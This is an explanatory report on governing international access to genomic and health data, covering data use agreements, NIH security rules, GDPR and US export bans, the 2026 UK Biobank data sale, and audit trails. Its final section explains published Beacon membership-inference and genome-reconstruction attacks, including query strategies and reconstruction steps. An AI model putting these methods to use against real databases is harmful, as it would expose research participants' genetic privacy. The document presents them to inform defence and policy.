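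A contract also binds only its parties, so UK Biobank's agreement does not bind someone who buys a leaked copy of its data. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes that data become much easier to redistribute once they have been shared, whatever the terms of use forbid. A data holder cannot easily check that another institution has deleted its copy. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee report (2026), about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data after their agreements ended. When people at Chinese hospitals broke the agreement that year, UK Biobank banned the hospitals but had to rely on their accounts of what had happened.

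An agreement between two institutions cannot stop a government from demanding the data. The standard clauses in UK Biobank's agreement require the recipient to warn UK Biobank of such a demand, where local law permits. American law gives NIH's data stronger protection within the United States, where a researcher covered by a Certificate of Confidentiality may not disclose identifiable information about a participant in any court case without the participant's consent. Foreign courts and police need not respect the certificate.

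### The security standard of January 2025

Since 25 January 2025, every researcher who receives controlled human genomic data from NIH has had to formally declare that the computers holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote this standard for companies and universities that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Its 110 controls cover matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how staff respond to a security breach. The University of Michigan told its researchers in its *ATTENTION* notice that the rule applied to 20 repositories and to projects that NIH does not fund.

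A university can make the declaration without having all 110 controls in place, so two universities that make it can have quite different levels of protection. COGR, an association of American research universities, asked NIH for more time. According to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2024), NIH refused but accepted gaps as long as an institution had done its best, assessed its systems and written a plan to deal with the remaining risks. NIH also accepts an equivalent international standard, ISO/IEC 27001/27002, which should help European universities.

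COGR warned that the cost would be substantial, especially for institutions without a compliant system to build on. The University of Pennsylvania planned a central cloud service and, according to Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*, required security training for every lab member with access. In October 2025, nine months after the deadline, Wake Forest University paused access to dbGaP and other controlled repositories while more than 25 internal teams worked on the required controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025).

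The standard also affected researchers who did not want genomic data. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, described Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who planned to use brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, a large American study of child development. Because the study also holds genomic data, its managers required compliant servers for all of its data. Lynn's group lost access for two months before it found a limited, temporary workaround. These cases show that the rule delayed some research, but not how much overall.

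The benefit is harder to judge. More secure servers help prevent outsiders from stealing downloaded genomes, but they do much less to stop approved users from misusing the data or other people from obtaining them under false pretences. PRIM&R, an association for research ethics, pointed NIH to a *New York Times* report in January 2026 that people had misused genetic data on more than 20,000 American children from the ABCD Study for "race science".

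### One GDPR, several readings

A data use agreement cannot permit what the law of the data holder's country forbids. In the EU, the GDPR prohibits the use of genetic and health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent qualifies, as does scientific research if EU or national law provides for it and includes suitable safeguards. Member states can also add their own conditions for genetic data, so the rules differ between them.

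Ireland and Finland have very different consent rules for health research. Irish regulations of 2018 generally require researchers to have a patient's explicit consent, unless a national committee waives the requirement. A Finnish law of 2019 lets a national permit authority, Findata, authorise research on health records without asking each patient. A study of old hospital records from both countries might therefore go ahead in Finland but stall in Ireland, even with the same aims and safeguards.

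Consent is also confusing because it can mean either agreeing to join a study, as a matter of research ethics, or a legal ground for using personal data. An organisation may obtain the first kind of consent but rely on a different legal ground. UK Biobank's volunteers all signed consent forms, yet its agreement lists "legitimate interests" and scientific research as the grounds for sharing their data under the UK GDPR. If UK Biobank relied on consent as its legal ground, it would have to show that the volunteers had agreed specifically enough to each use, which is difficult for a resource that researchers will use for decades.

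The GDPR's introduction accepts that people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" before the exact research is known. In 2019 Germany's data protection authorities read this narrowly, accepting broad consent only where researchers could not describe their purpose more precisely, and they wanted extra safeguards. A Finnish dataset and a German one can therefore carry the same DUO codes but be subject to different legal conditions.

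Lawyers also disagree about whether coded data (with names replaced by numbers) still count as personal data when a foreign researcher holds them without the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The case, between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, a banking authority, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. Genomes are harder to treat this way because the sequence itself can help identify someone, and UK Biobank tells researchers to handle its coded data as personal data in any case.

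### The European Health Data Space

The EU has tried to reduce these differences with the European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025. Each member state must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on requests to reuse health data. Researchers will apply to it for a permit and will normally get a decision within three months. If it grants the permit, the access body will collect the data from hospitals and other holders and let the researchers analyse it in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a trusted research environment. They will be able to download only results that are not personal data.

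Under the regulation, researchers do not need each patient's consent, but patients can opt out. This would remove much of the argument about consent forms for the Lisbon researcher. She could also send one application for data in several countries, though each national body would still decide about its own country's data.

She will have to wait, though, because the rules on reuse apply to most types of health data from March 2029 but to genetic and genomic data only from March 2031. Even then, member states may keep stricter safeguards for genetic data, so the differences may shrink but not disappear. The regulation could simplify the committee's decision and the contract, but it will not solve the problems the four children's hospitals had with incompatible data and closed networks.

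### The American bans

The United States restricts the sharing of genomic data abroad for national security as well as privacy reasons. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which aimed to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from hostile governments. The Justice Department published its rule under the order in January 2025, and most of it took effect on 8 April. The rule restricts transactions that would give such data to a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela) or to people and companies tied to one.

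Because the department treats genomes as especially sensitive, its rule applies to human genomic data on more than 100 Americans, while the threshold is 10,000 people for health records and 100,000 for ordinary personal identifiers. The rule applies even if the names are removed or the data is encrypted. An American company that licenses bulk genomic data to a company in a country not on the list, such as Portugal, must require it by contract not to resell the data to a country of concern. Violations can lead to criminal penalties, which a data use agreement cannot impose.

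The rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, so much NIH-funded research falls outside it. On 2 April 2025, NIH separately announced that from 4 April it would bar institutions in the six countries, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, from its controlled repositories and the data in them. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) contains no grace period and no exception for projects already under way.

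The ban depends on where an institution is, regardless of the researcher's citizenship, so an American at a university in Shanghai cannot apply. The agreement lets NIH end access at any time and for any reason, so NIH did not have to accuse any institution of breaking it. An excluded hospital that had followed every rule had little contractual ground for complaint.

### The proposal of December 2025

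NIH then proposed extending the controls beyond genomic repositories. Its draft (NIH, 2025) would require all NIH-supported research that produces human data to protect 11 types of data, including genomes, protein measurements, health records, individual clinical trial results and images of the face or head. Repositories would have to review each request in advance, verify the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the six countries and follow NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. Researchers could share the data openly only if participants explicitly consented and an institutional review found very low risk, or if US law or an international agreement allowed it.

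NIH would not count a repository as controlled if users only had to register, so registered access would not be enough for the listed types. But NIH suggested that it might issue guidance exempting summary results, which it defines to include effect sizes and standard errors. The Lisbon researcher collects these figures from each site, and the exemption would let them cross borders without the full controls.

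Most objections concerned the breadth of the draft. CASC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and Proposed Revisions* (2026), from a group of academic computing centres, supported the aims but objected to applying the controls to all human data from the start of a project. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, thought the NIST standard suited data that could affect national security but said few NIH-funded datasets carry that much risk. The consortium behind the ABCD Study said the draft would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy*. The Association of American Universities (AAU) found key terms ambiguous and wanted NIH to define "equivalent security standards" and "data lifecycle". It asked, for example, whether the lifecycle includes an ethics board's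 early review of a study.

NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and published them as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Their publication did not settle whether NIH would adopt the draft or in what form. Meanwhile, NIH continued to tighten its existing rules, requiring its own repositories to meet further standards on security and on how they accept data from 25 February 2026.

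### Should a country's researchers be shut out?

The security argument for the bans starts with the weakness of contracts. A hospital in Shanghai may sign in good faith, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so the hospital could not cite its agreement with NIH to refuse an order. Genomic data also stay sensitive for longer than most secrets, because a person cannot change her genome, which also reveals something about her relatives. A government that obtained a large collection could keep it until better techniques made it easier to identify the people. On this view, NIH should act before any misuse occurs, because it might never learn of the misuse and could not undo it.

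The argument is strongest for data that users can download. It is weaker when users work in a trusted research environment where someone inspects every file before it leaves, because they can then look at records but not easily take a complete copy. Under NIH's ban, an institution in one of the six countries loses access whether it would have received the files or only logged in to a platform in the United States.

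The bans harm science in both countries by excluding researchers who have done nothing wrong. The only other known patient with a rare variant may be in Wuhan. Studies that lack people of Chinese ancestry are less useful for treating them, including those who live in America. Countries also tend to answer restrictions with their own. Chinese regulations of 2019 already limit what foreign organisations may do with genetic material and data from China, so researchers in each country now need permission from both governments.

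The bans also don't address some of the most common ways that data leak. Approved researchers have accidentally posted portions of UK Biobank's data online along with their analysis code. Researchers in any country can make this mistake, so excluding six countries doesn't prevent it, but an output check can.

Unlike NIH, UK Biobank is open to all genuine researchers regardless of location, according to UK Biobank's FAQ, though it has discussed certain categories of applicant with British security advisers. It bans particular institutions after a breach. This is fairer to careful researchers, but it acts only after the harm is done, as in the 2026 breach. NIH's notice cites no misuse by any of the institutions it excluded. Its ban seems defensible as a precaution for data that people can download. But excluding every institution in a country seems disproportionate when the data stay on a well-guarded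 platform, unless NIH can explain why its output checks would fail.

### Who is liable for a shared decision?

The agreements above assume one holder and one recipient, but in a federation several organisations contribute to each decision to grant access. Suppose a researcher leaves her university in March, but its login service keeps confirming her position until June. In May she presents a valid passport to the Finnish node, opens a dataset and copies out patients' records. The university made the first mistake, but the broker passed it on, the visa issuer signed a permission that depended on it, and the node released the records.

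Under a contract like UK Biobank's, the data holder could claim against the university, which is responsible for its own researchers, but not against the broker or the visa issuer, because neither signed it. It might not be able to claim against her collaborators' institutions either, unless they had broken their own agreements. Under NIH's simpler, less generous terms, each party bears the losses from its own activities, and NIH, as a federal agency, is liable only as far as the Federal Tort Claims Act allows.

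The patients can separately claim compensation under the GDPR from any organisation that took part in the unlawful processing and was at fault. Each of these organisations can be liable for the whole amount, and the one that pays can recover shares from the others. An organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The institutions can therefore divide the cost by contract, but the patients keep their right to claim.

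It is less certain whether a credential issuer counts as taking part. EU law treats an organisation as a controller, with full legal responsibility, if it helps decide why and how personal data are used. In Fashion ID (2019), the Court of Justice held that joint controllers are responsible only for the stages of processing they help decide. In a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising association, it held that a body that sets the rules for recording people's consent can be a joint controller even if it never sees their data.

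By analogy, a joint committee that approves requests for several nodes is probably a controller, even though it never receives the genomes. A broker that only relays a university's statement about a researcher has a stronger argument that it is not a controller, at least of the patients' data. UK Biobank's agreement states that UK Biobank and the recipient are never joint controllers, but a court would look at who made the decisions in practice.

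The European Health Data Space divides responsibility more clearly. The hospital is the controller when it hands over the data, the access body when it prepares them, and the researcher's side when she analyses them in the secure environment. But the regulation gives no separate role to a passport broker or visa issuer, so a federation that uses passports has to define their duties itself. Its members could agree how quickly a university must report that someone has left, who keeps the login records and who pays if a false statement leads to a leak. Without such an agreement, the node that holds the data is the easiest target for a claim, so its lawyers will have good reason to repeat every check instead of trusting another institution's visa.

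## Do audit trails catch people who break the agreement?

When records leak from a federation, the audit trail should show members who accessed what, when, under which permission, and what left the system. UK Biobank's breach of April 2026 tested such a trail on a large scale, and the trail played no part in discovering the breach.

### What a useful audit trail records

Suppose the Lisbon researcher logs in to the Finnish node, analyses some records and exports a table of results. To reconstruct the session months later, an investigator would need roughly these entries in the audit trail.

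| Entry | Example | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Her university account, from a laptop it had never used before | Whether someone else may have been using the account |
| Permission | The Finnish committee's approval of 2 March 2026 | Whether she had valid approval at that moment |
| Data opened | 12 columns on 3,000 patients | Whether she opened more than her project needed |
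| Program run | The exact version of her code | How she produced the exported file |
| File exported | Its name, size and digital fingerprint | Whether a file found elsewhere is the same one |
| Release | The checker's name and the time | Who let the file out |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the original fingerprint cannot identify an edited copy. A careful holder therefore also keeps a copy of each exported file.

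These entries record what each account did, so they reliably identify a person only if nobody else uses the account. If a colleague borrows the Lisbon researcher's login, the trail will show her name beside everything he does. The laptop or the hour of the session might reveal that someone else was using her account, but only if somebody examines them.

The data holder needs to read the whole trail, and a regulator may need to after a breach. The researcher's university has a reason to see her logins, because it vouches for her identity. It would help if she could see them too, since she is the person most likely to notice a session she never started. Nobody who uses the data should be able to edit the trail. The trail should not be public, because it would reveal unpublished research questions.

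Misuse is harder to detect in a federation because each node logs only its own part of the activity. Finland, Germany and Norway might each record one modest export, but nobody would see all three unless the nodes had agreed to compare logs.

### Logging, monitoring and blocking

Logging only records an action. Monitoring means that staff or software check the records for signs of misuse and raise an alert. Blocking prevents an action until a person or an automated check approves it.

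If a user tries to export 3,000 patients' records, a system that only keeps logs will help the data holder only after the leak has been discovered some other way. With monitoring, the holder might get an alert that evening, but the file would already be on the user's laptop. An output check, which is a form of blocking, holds the file back until a checker has looked at it.

Because misuse is rare, false alerts from monitoring can also far outnumber genuine ones. If a platform's users export 50,000 files a month and three contain patients' records, an alarm that catches all three and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 500 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in 160 will be genuine, and staff who have already dismissed a hundred false alerts may well dismiss a genuine one.

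### The listings on Xianyu

UK Biobank began letting approved researchers download its data in 2012. In 2021 it opened its Research Analysis Platform (UKB-RAP), which an American software company runs on cloud servers in Britain. From mid-2024 it required nearly all researchers to work on the platform.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download. Three appeared to offer records of individual people.

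UK Biobank's Oversight Committee investigated and reported in June. The committee was part of UK Biobank's own board and had the organisation's general counsel as its secretary, though it hired an independent risk expert. It described the three listings as follows.

| What the seller offered | Project that staff traced it to | What the hospital said |
|---|---|---|
| Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a registered colleague's login |
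| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' identifiers | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | The dataset on offer was not the one its project had received |
| Records including a limited set of health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's login |

In the first case, staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent them screenshots. In the third, a contractor obtained part of the dataset. The contractor acquired five datasets linked to Xianyu listings, four of which contained only public statistics.

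The second case is still unclear. The lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital obtained details of the dataset from the seller and told UK Biobank that it did not match his team's data. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and traced the dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, which had collaborators at three other institutions. But the identifiers in the seller's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and by June nobody had explained how they got there. By then UK Biobank had banned both hospitals in the Beijing project, but said it might reconsider when the investigation ended.

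A second anonymous informant wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. The informant alleged that the company was using participants' records without permission and supplied a sample. Analysts could not conclusively link the sample to any project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. UK Biobank demanded that the university have the material removed and explain its relationship with the company.

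Alibaba took down the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved, and it now searches automatically for new ones. The committee believes that nobody bought data through the listings. That is hard to test because sellers deliver files outside Xianyu, through channels such as online storage. Removing a listing therefore does not recall any copy that a seller has already passed on.

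### How staff traced the data

UK Biobank could identify the projects because it gives each volunteer a different made-up number in each approved project, as *Work Effectively on the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform (UKB RAP)* explains. Only UK Biobank can match these numbers across projects, so its analysts could compare a seller's sample with the data supplied to each one.

A small sample is enough to identify a project. Suppose each project uses 500,000 numbers, chosen at random from 9 million possibilities. A number from one project would have about a 1 in 18 chance of also appearing in another project's set. The chance that ten numbers would all appear there is about 1 in 3.6 trillion, so a screenshot showing ten rows would point to one project with near certainty.

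The method identifies a project but not the person who copied the data, which is why UK Biobank had to ask the hospitals. A thief could also replace the numbers with new ones. Analysts might still recognise the records from their health information, but they could not tell which project had leaked them if several had received the same columns. An AI evaluator could similarly try giving each recipient of a private test set slightly different wording, although a recipient who compared two copies would spot the differences.

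### How the files left the platform

In August 2024 UK Biobank marked every file it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable, including files in thousands of existing project workspaces. Researchers could still download files they had created themselves, because they needed to take out their results, for example to publish them.

A user could open a supplied table, alter it and save it as a new file, which the platform would treat as a result. UK Biobank's rules forbade this and its compulsory training covered researchers' obligations, but no software checked whether a "result" contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people behind all three listings modified and exported the data this way.

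The company that runs the platform watches for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, and some of its alerts had led UK Biobank to add a login step. But the alerts come after the activity has happened. UK Biobank also paid an outside firm to search the internet and the dark web for its data. None of these measures detected the listings, and the independent risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the anonymous email.

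The audit trail has been of limited use even in the investigation. After the breach, UK Biobank obtained archived logs from the platform company going back to mid-2024. The committee warned that these might be incomplete, and it published its report before the review of them was finished. Its account of the exports therefore relies heavily on statements from the hospitals and their lead researchers, which UK Biobank could not independently verify. The Second Xiangya researcher said that the postgraduate had been made to delete the data, and the Tongji researcher said that an inspection of the employee's storage devices had found nothing more. Both statements may be true, but each hospital had an interest in making its own. The committee also does not know what motivated the sellers or who stood to gain.

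UK Biobank had known about the missing output check. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that GP records would not go onto the platform until the check was in place. The three parties had therefore judged the platform unready for GP records while it continued to hold diagnosis codes, protein measurements and genomes under weaker controls. In March 2026 medConfidential, a British campaign group for medical privacy, wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it.

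UK Biobank's explanation is the cost of checking by hand. It says that nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month and that manual checks would take around 80 full-time staff. The committee put the number at 80 or more. That is one checker for about 60 active researchers. If each checker cost £50,000 a year, together they would cost £4 million a year. Wellcome, a research charity, had given £20 million to set up the platform, so the expense would have been large but not absurd. UK Biobank chose instead to develop an automated check, and it was still choosing suppliers when the listings appeared.

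A limit on file size would be cheaper, and UK Biobank planned one after the breach, according to the PHG Foundation. On its own, it would do little against a thief who wanted only a few columns. A table with a seven-digit identifier and one diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people is about 6.5 megabytes. A legitimate file of results for 10 million DNA variants, at 60 characters each, is about 600 megabytes, so a limit low enough to block the table would also block the legitimate file.

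### Copies beyond the platform

A platform's audit trail does not record what people do with data after they download it. Before UK Biobank required researchers to use its platform, it allowed about 1,500 institutions to download its data, and by mid-2024 it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, and UK Biobank has no log that would show whether they still hold them.

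About 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data in April 2026, and the last of them could keep it until April 2027. About 200 institutions also had exemptions from the 2024 rule. Researchers who work with medical images, for example, had objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. The committee recommended auditing deletions, with the most effort where the risk is highest. An audit can check the server that an institution declares, but it may miss a copy on a former student's laptop.

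Researchers also spread copies when they accidentally post data alongside their analysis code. UK Biobank says this became more common during 2025, as journals encouraged researchers to use public repositories such as GitHub. It now scans for misplaced data every day and penalises the researchers responsible. It has also suspended a major American university because of one researcher's carelessness. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year.

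Daily scans can find data that a researcher accidentally posts on GitHub, because the post is public and under her own name, but they are much less likely to find a private sale. An output check would stop both if the data had never left the platform, because the researcher would have no copy to post or sell.

Some critics think the review concentrated too much on China. According to medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026), the minister had told the Commons that Yale University broke the rules, and the group objected that the review did not look at Yale. The committee's terms of reference covered UK Biobank's systems and culture as well as the sale, but it investigated only the Chinese cases in detail. The public therefore has a detailed account of three deliberate exports and much less information about the accidental postings, which seem to have been far more numerous.

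American oversight has a similar gap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for active checks in an April 2025 report on how NIH oversees the security of human genomic data. NIH relies largely on what institutions declare about their own computers, and most of its controlled data have traditionally gone out as downloads. Its archive can record that a university received a dataset, but not who later opened the files there. The university's server may log that, as the NIST standard requires, but the log stays with the institution that NIH would be investigating.

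### Closing and reopening the platform

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April, the day a minister announced the breach in Parliament. The closure interrupted analyses that were running. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to say that it expected to reopen in the first part of May. Users soon complained that they had missed thesis deadlines and that milestones on funded projects were at risk. The missing check mostly harmed people who had kept to the agreement.

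The committee then said that the platform would stay closed until it had an output check, probably a manual one at first. UK Biobank later decided to reopen the platform before it had one. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, planned a phased return from September in which researchers could analyse data but take nothing away. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Elsewhere, UK Biobank has given dates for the automated check ranging from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2027.

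UK Biobank will let institutions return only if they are up to date with training, annual reports and deletion of old data. This gives the 700 or so institutions that have not answered years of reminders a strong reason to reply. But UK Biobank would still have only their statement that the data are gone.

According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the platform could also not reopen until external experts had confirmed that it was secure and the public bodies that supply health records were satisfied with it. UK Biobank also promises controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

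The platform was still closed at the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had found that the platform met the requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national health data bodies, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November. By early December the reopening seemed to be under way or close. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December session on the "staged reopening" and what they will be able to take off the platform.

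Meanwhile, in the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026), the minister promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that give approved users access to human genomes.

### Do secure platforms build trust or replace it?

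Mackenzie Graham and colleagues argued in *Trust and the Goldacre Review* (2023) that "trusted research environments", despite their name, reduce the need for trust instead of building it. They were replying to a government-commissioned review that had recommended such platforms for NHS data. Trusting a researcher means relying on her when she could let you down. If the platform prevents her from removing anyone's records, volunteers no longer have to rely on her honesty in that respect.

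The UK Biobank case supports much of this argument. The agreement, training and vetting all relied on researchers to behave well, and they failed to stop a few people who did not. According to the hospitals, two of those people had never been vetted or trained. An output check works the same way whoever is logged in, so it would probably have stopped the exports. But a check can make mistakes, and some permitted results can reveal information about individuals.

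The opposing view is that volunteers still have to trust someone. They cannot read the logs or inspect the exported files, so a secure platform moves their trust from thousands of researchers to the organisation that runs it, and good controls give them a reason for that trust. On this view, UK Biobank was more to blame for its failure than the researchers were, because it described its platform as secure and controlled while knowing that users could save participants' records as results.

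The volunteers' reactions fit this second view better. The committee found that they were most upset about learning of the breach from the news before UK Biobank had told them. UK Biobank had known since 14 April but did not start emailing volunteers until 28 April or sending letters until 1 May. Output checks would not have prevented this delay. The committee reported that the tone of volunteers' responses improved once UK Biobank had written to them.

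By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700. Earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, though nobody was alleging a sale at the time. The low number is weak evidence that trust survived, because withdrawing takes effort and cannot recall leaked data. Volunteers had also given their samples and most of their information between 2006 and 2010. A better test would be whether people agree to join the next such study.

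Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes a position between the two. He argues that a data holder should keep its existing review of applicants but also oversee researchers for as long as they have the data. He wants logs and secure platforms tied to institutions that answer for what happens after access is granted, along with open communication with participants. The anonymous email is a good reason to keep the review of applicants, because the first person to act against the sale was a researcher who chose to report it. A data holder that relied only on technical barriers would have little reason to cultivate such people.

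A system that relies on trusting the operator needs someone to check the operator. An ethics committee approved UK Biobank's arrangements in 2021 and was due to review them in April 2026, the month of the breach, but UK Biobank had requested and received a six-month extension. The Health Research Authority, which oversees such committees, announced in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) an investigation into whether there had been a serious breach of that approval. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, argues in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that good practice for secure platforms already exists, but that there is no system-wide oversight to make sure everyone follows it.

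## What can leak when the data stay where they are?

An output check like the one UK Biobank is planning would stop a file of participants' records from leaving the platform, but someone could still collect many permitted answers and work out from them what the records contain. Federated access is inherently open to this slower kind of leak because it sends out answers instead of data.

Geneticists worry about two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has some of a person's DNA data and finds out whether that person is in a dataset. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the records in the dataset. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when the dataset includes only people with HIV.

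### From pooled frequencies to yes-or-no answers

Geneticists used to publish how common each variant was among a study's participants. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that these figures were not anonymous, though they had seemed so because each was an average over many people. They mixed the DNA of known people, in groups of two to more than 200, and tested whether they could detect each person in the mixture.

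The method used by Homer and colleagues compares three numbers at each of about 500,000 positions in the genome: the person's own frequency for a given letter (0, 0.5 or 1, because everyone has two copies), the frequency in the mixture, and the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose a woman has two copies of A at one position, so her frequency is 1. If the frequency is 0.40 in the reference population and 0.41 in the mixture, she is closer to the mixture by 0.01. One such difference could easily be chance. But if her DNA is in the mixture, she will tend to be closer to it than to the reference population, and over half a million positions the small differences add up to a clear signal. Homer and colleagues detected people who had supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA. NIH and the Wellcome Trust then limited public access to data that they had considered anonymous,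 according to Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*.

Beacon, which at first gave only a yes or no for each variant, looked much safer. GA4GH had judged the risk acceptable because the questions were narrow, each database would hold many genomes, and an attacker would already need the victim's genome. In 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante of Stanford University showed that the answers could reveal whether a person was in the database. Their attacker asks about variants that the victim has and compares the number of yeses with the number expected if the victim were not in the Beacon. In a Beacon with 1,000 people, 5,000 questions were enough, and *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* recounts that 250 were enough in one with 65.

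Raisaro and colleagues made the attack far more efficient by asking about the victim's rarest variants first. They built a Beacon from about 250 people of European ancestry and needed three questions to detect every member they tested, while misclassifying 5 per cent of non-members as members. With variant frequencies from East Asian populations, a poor match for the people in the Beacon, they still needed only 36 questions.

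### Why five answers can be enough

Suppose a Beacon holds 1,000 people, and the attacker asks about a variant with a frequency of 0.0001, or one in 10,000 chromosomes. The 1,000 people have 2,000 copies of that position between them. The chance that at least one copy has the variant is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 0.18.

So if the victim is not in the Beacon, the attacker will still get a "yes" about 18 per cent of the time. Suppose the attacker knows five such variants in the victim's genome, and the Beacon returns "yes" to all five. If the variants are independent, this would happen by chance about once in 5,100 tries (0.1813 to the fifth power). A single "no" would show that the victim is not there, unless one of the two records of her genome contains an error.

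Five yeses are strong evidence, but how sure they make the attacker also depends on what the attacker already knew. If the attacker knows only that the victim lives in a country of 10 million, the chance that she is one of the 1,000 people in the Beacon starts at one in 10,000, and five yeses raise it to about 34 per cent. If the attacker knows that she attends a clinic that sent one patient in a hundred to the study, the chance starts at one in 100, and the same answers raise it to about 98 per cent. Ten yeses would make even the first attacker more than 99.9 per cent sure.

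The size of the Beacon matters even more.

| People in the Beacon | Chance of a "yes" if the victim is absent | Chance that all five answers are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 330 million |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | About 1 in 2 |
| 100,000 | Almost 1 | Almost certain |

In a Beacon of 100,000 people, at least one person almost certainly carries any given variant of this frequency, so a "yes" reveals almost nothing about the victim. The attacker would need rarer variants. Small databases of patients with one disease are therefore the most exposed, and membership in them also reveals the most.

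### Inferring what nobody asked

Keeping the riskiest parts of their genomes private does not protect people well, as Nora von Thenen, Erman Ayday and Ercument Cicek showed in 2019, because people tend to inherit nearby variants together. An attacker who knows that two variants usually occur together can often guess the Beacon's answer about one from its answer about the other. This attack needs fewer questions than earlier ones, and it works even when the attacker has no data on the victim's rarest variants.

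Changes to a database also reveal information. If a Beacon returns "no" for a variant on Monday and "yes" on Wednesday, and one person joined on Tuesday, that person has the variant. *Genome Reconstruction Attacks Against Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (2020) showed how to rebuild genomes this way, using correlations between variants to separate people who had joined at the same time. The attacker needs copies of the Beacon's answers from before and after the victim joined, which requires patience and knowing roughly when the victim joined.

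Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025), in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, removed the need for dates or for any of the victims' DNA. Their attacker knows only how many people are in the Beacon and some public facts about how variants go together, and asks about 1,000 variants. Many Beacons return the frequency of each variant along with the "yes". The attacker then builds a table of imaginary people and proceeds as follows:

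1. Assign each variant at random to the right number of people, so that the table matches the reported frequencies.
2. Adjust the table until variants occur together about as often as they do in the general population.
3. Adjust it again to restore the frequencies, and repeat both adjustments until the table settles.

On a simulated Beacon of 50 people, the attack had an F1 score of 70 per cent. F1 is high only if the attacker finds most of the real variants and most of the variants they assign are correct. The random first step alone scored 45 per cent, so the correlations made a large difference. On a second dataset, the attack scored 67 per cent with frequencies and 53 per cent with only yes-or-no answers. The score fell to 32 per cent when Saleem and colleagues used background frequencies from the wrong population.

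These Beacons were tiny, with at most 100 people, and the scores fell as the Beacons grew. A reconstructed genome also has no name attached. But Saleem and colleagues used their reconstructions to look for the same people in another simulated Beacon, and found 41 of 50 with at most 21 questions each. An attacker might therefore get a victim's genome from a Beacon that seemed harmless. This weakens the usual reassurance about Beacons, which GA4GH gave in *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing*, that an attack works only in the exceptional case where the attacker already has the genome of the victim or a close relative.

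### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to give coarser answers. Saleem and colleagues advise Beacon operators not to report frequencies. Raisaro and colleagues tested a Beacon that returned "yes" only when at least two people had the variant. This largely defeated the attack but hid about 40 per cent of the variants in the database, including the rare ones that researchers most want to find. When the Beacon instead gave false answers for 15 per cent of the variants found in only one person, the attack's success rate stayed below 35 per cent and about 6 per cent of answers were wrong. A doctor who receives one of those false answers may conclude that no similar patient exists.

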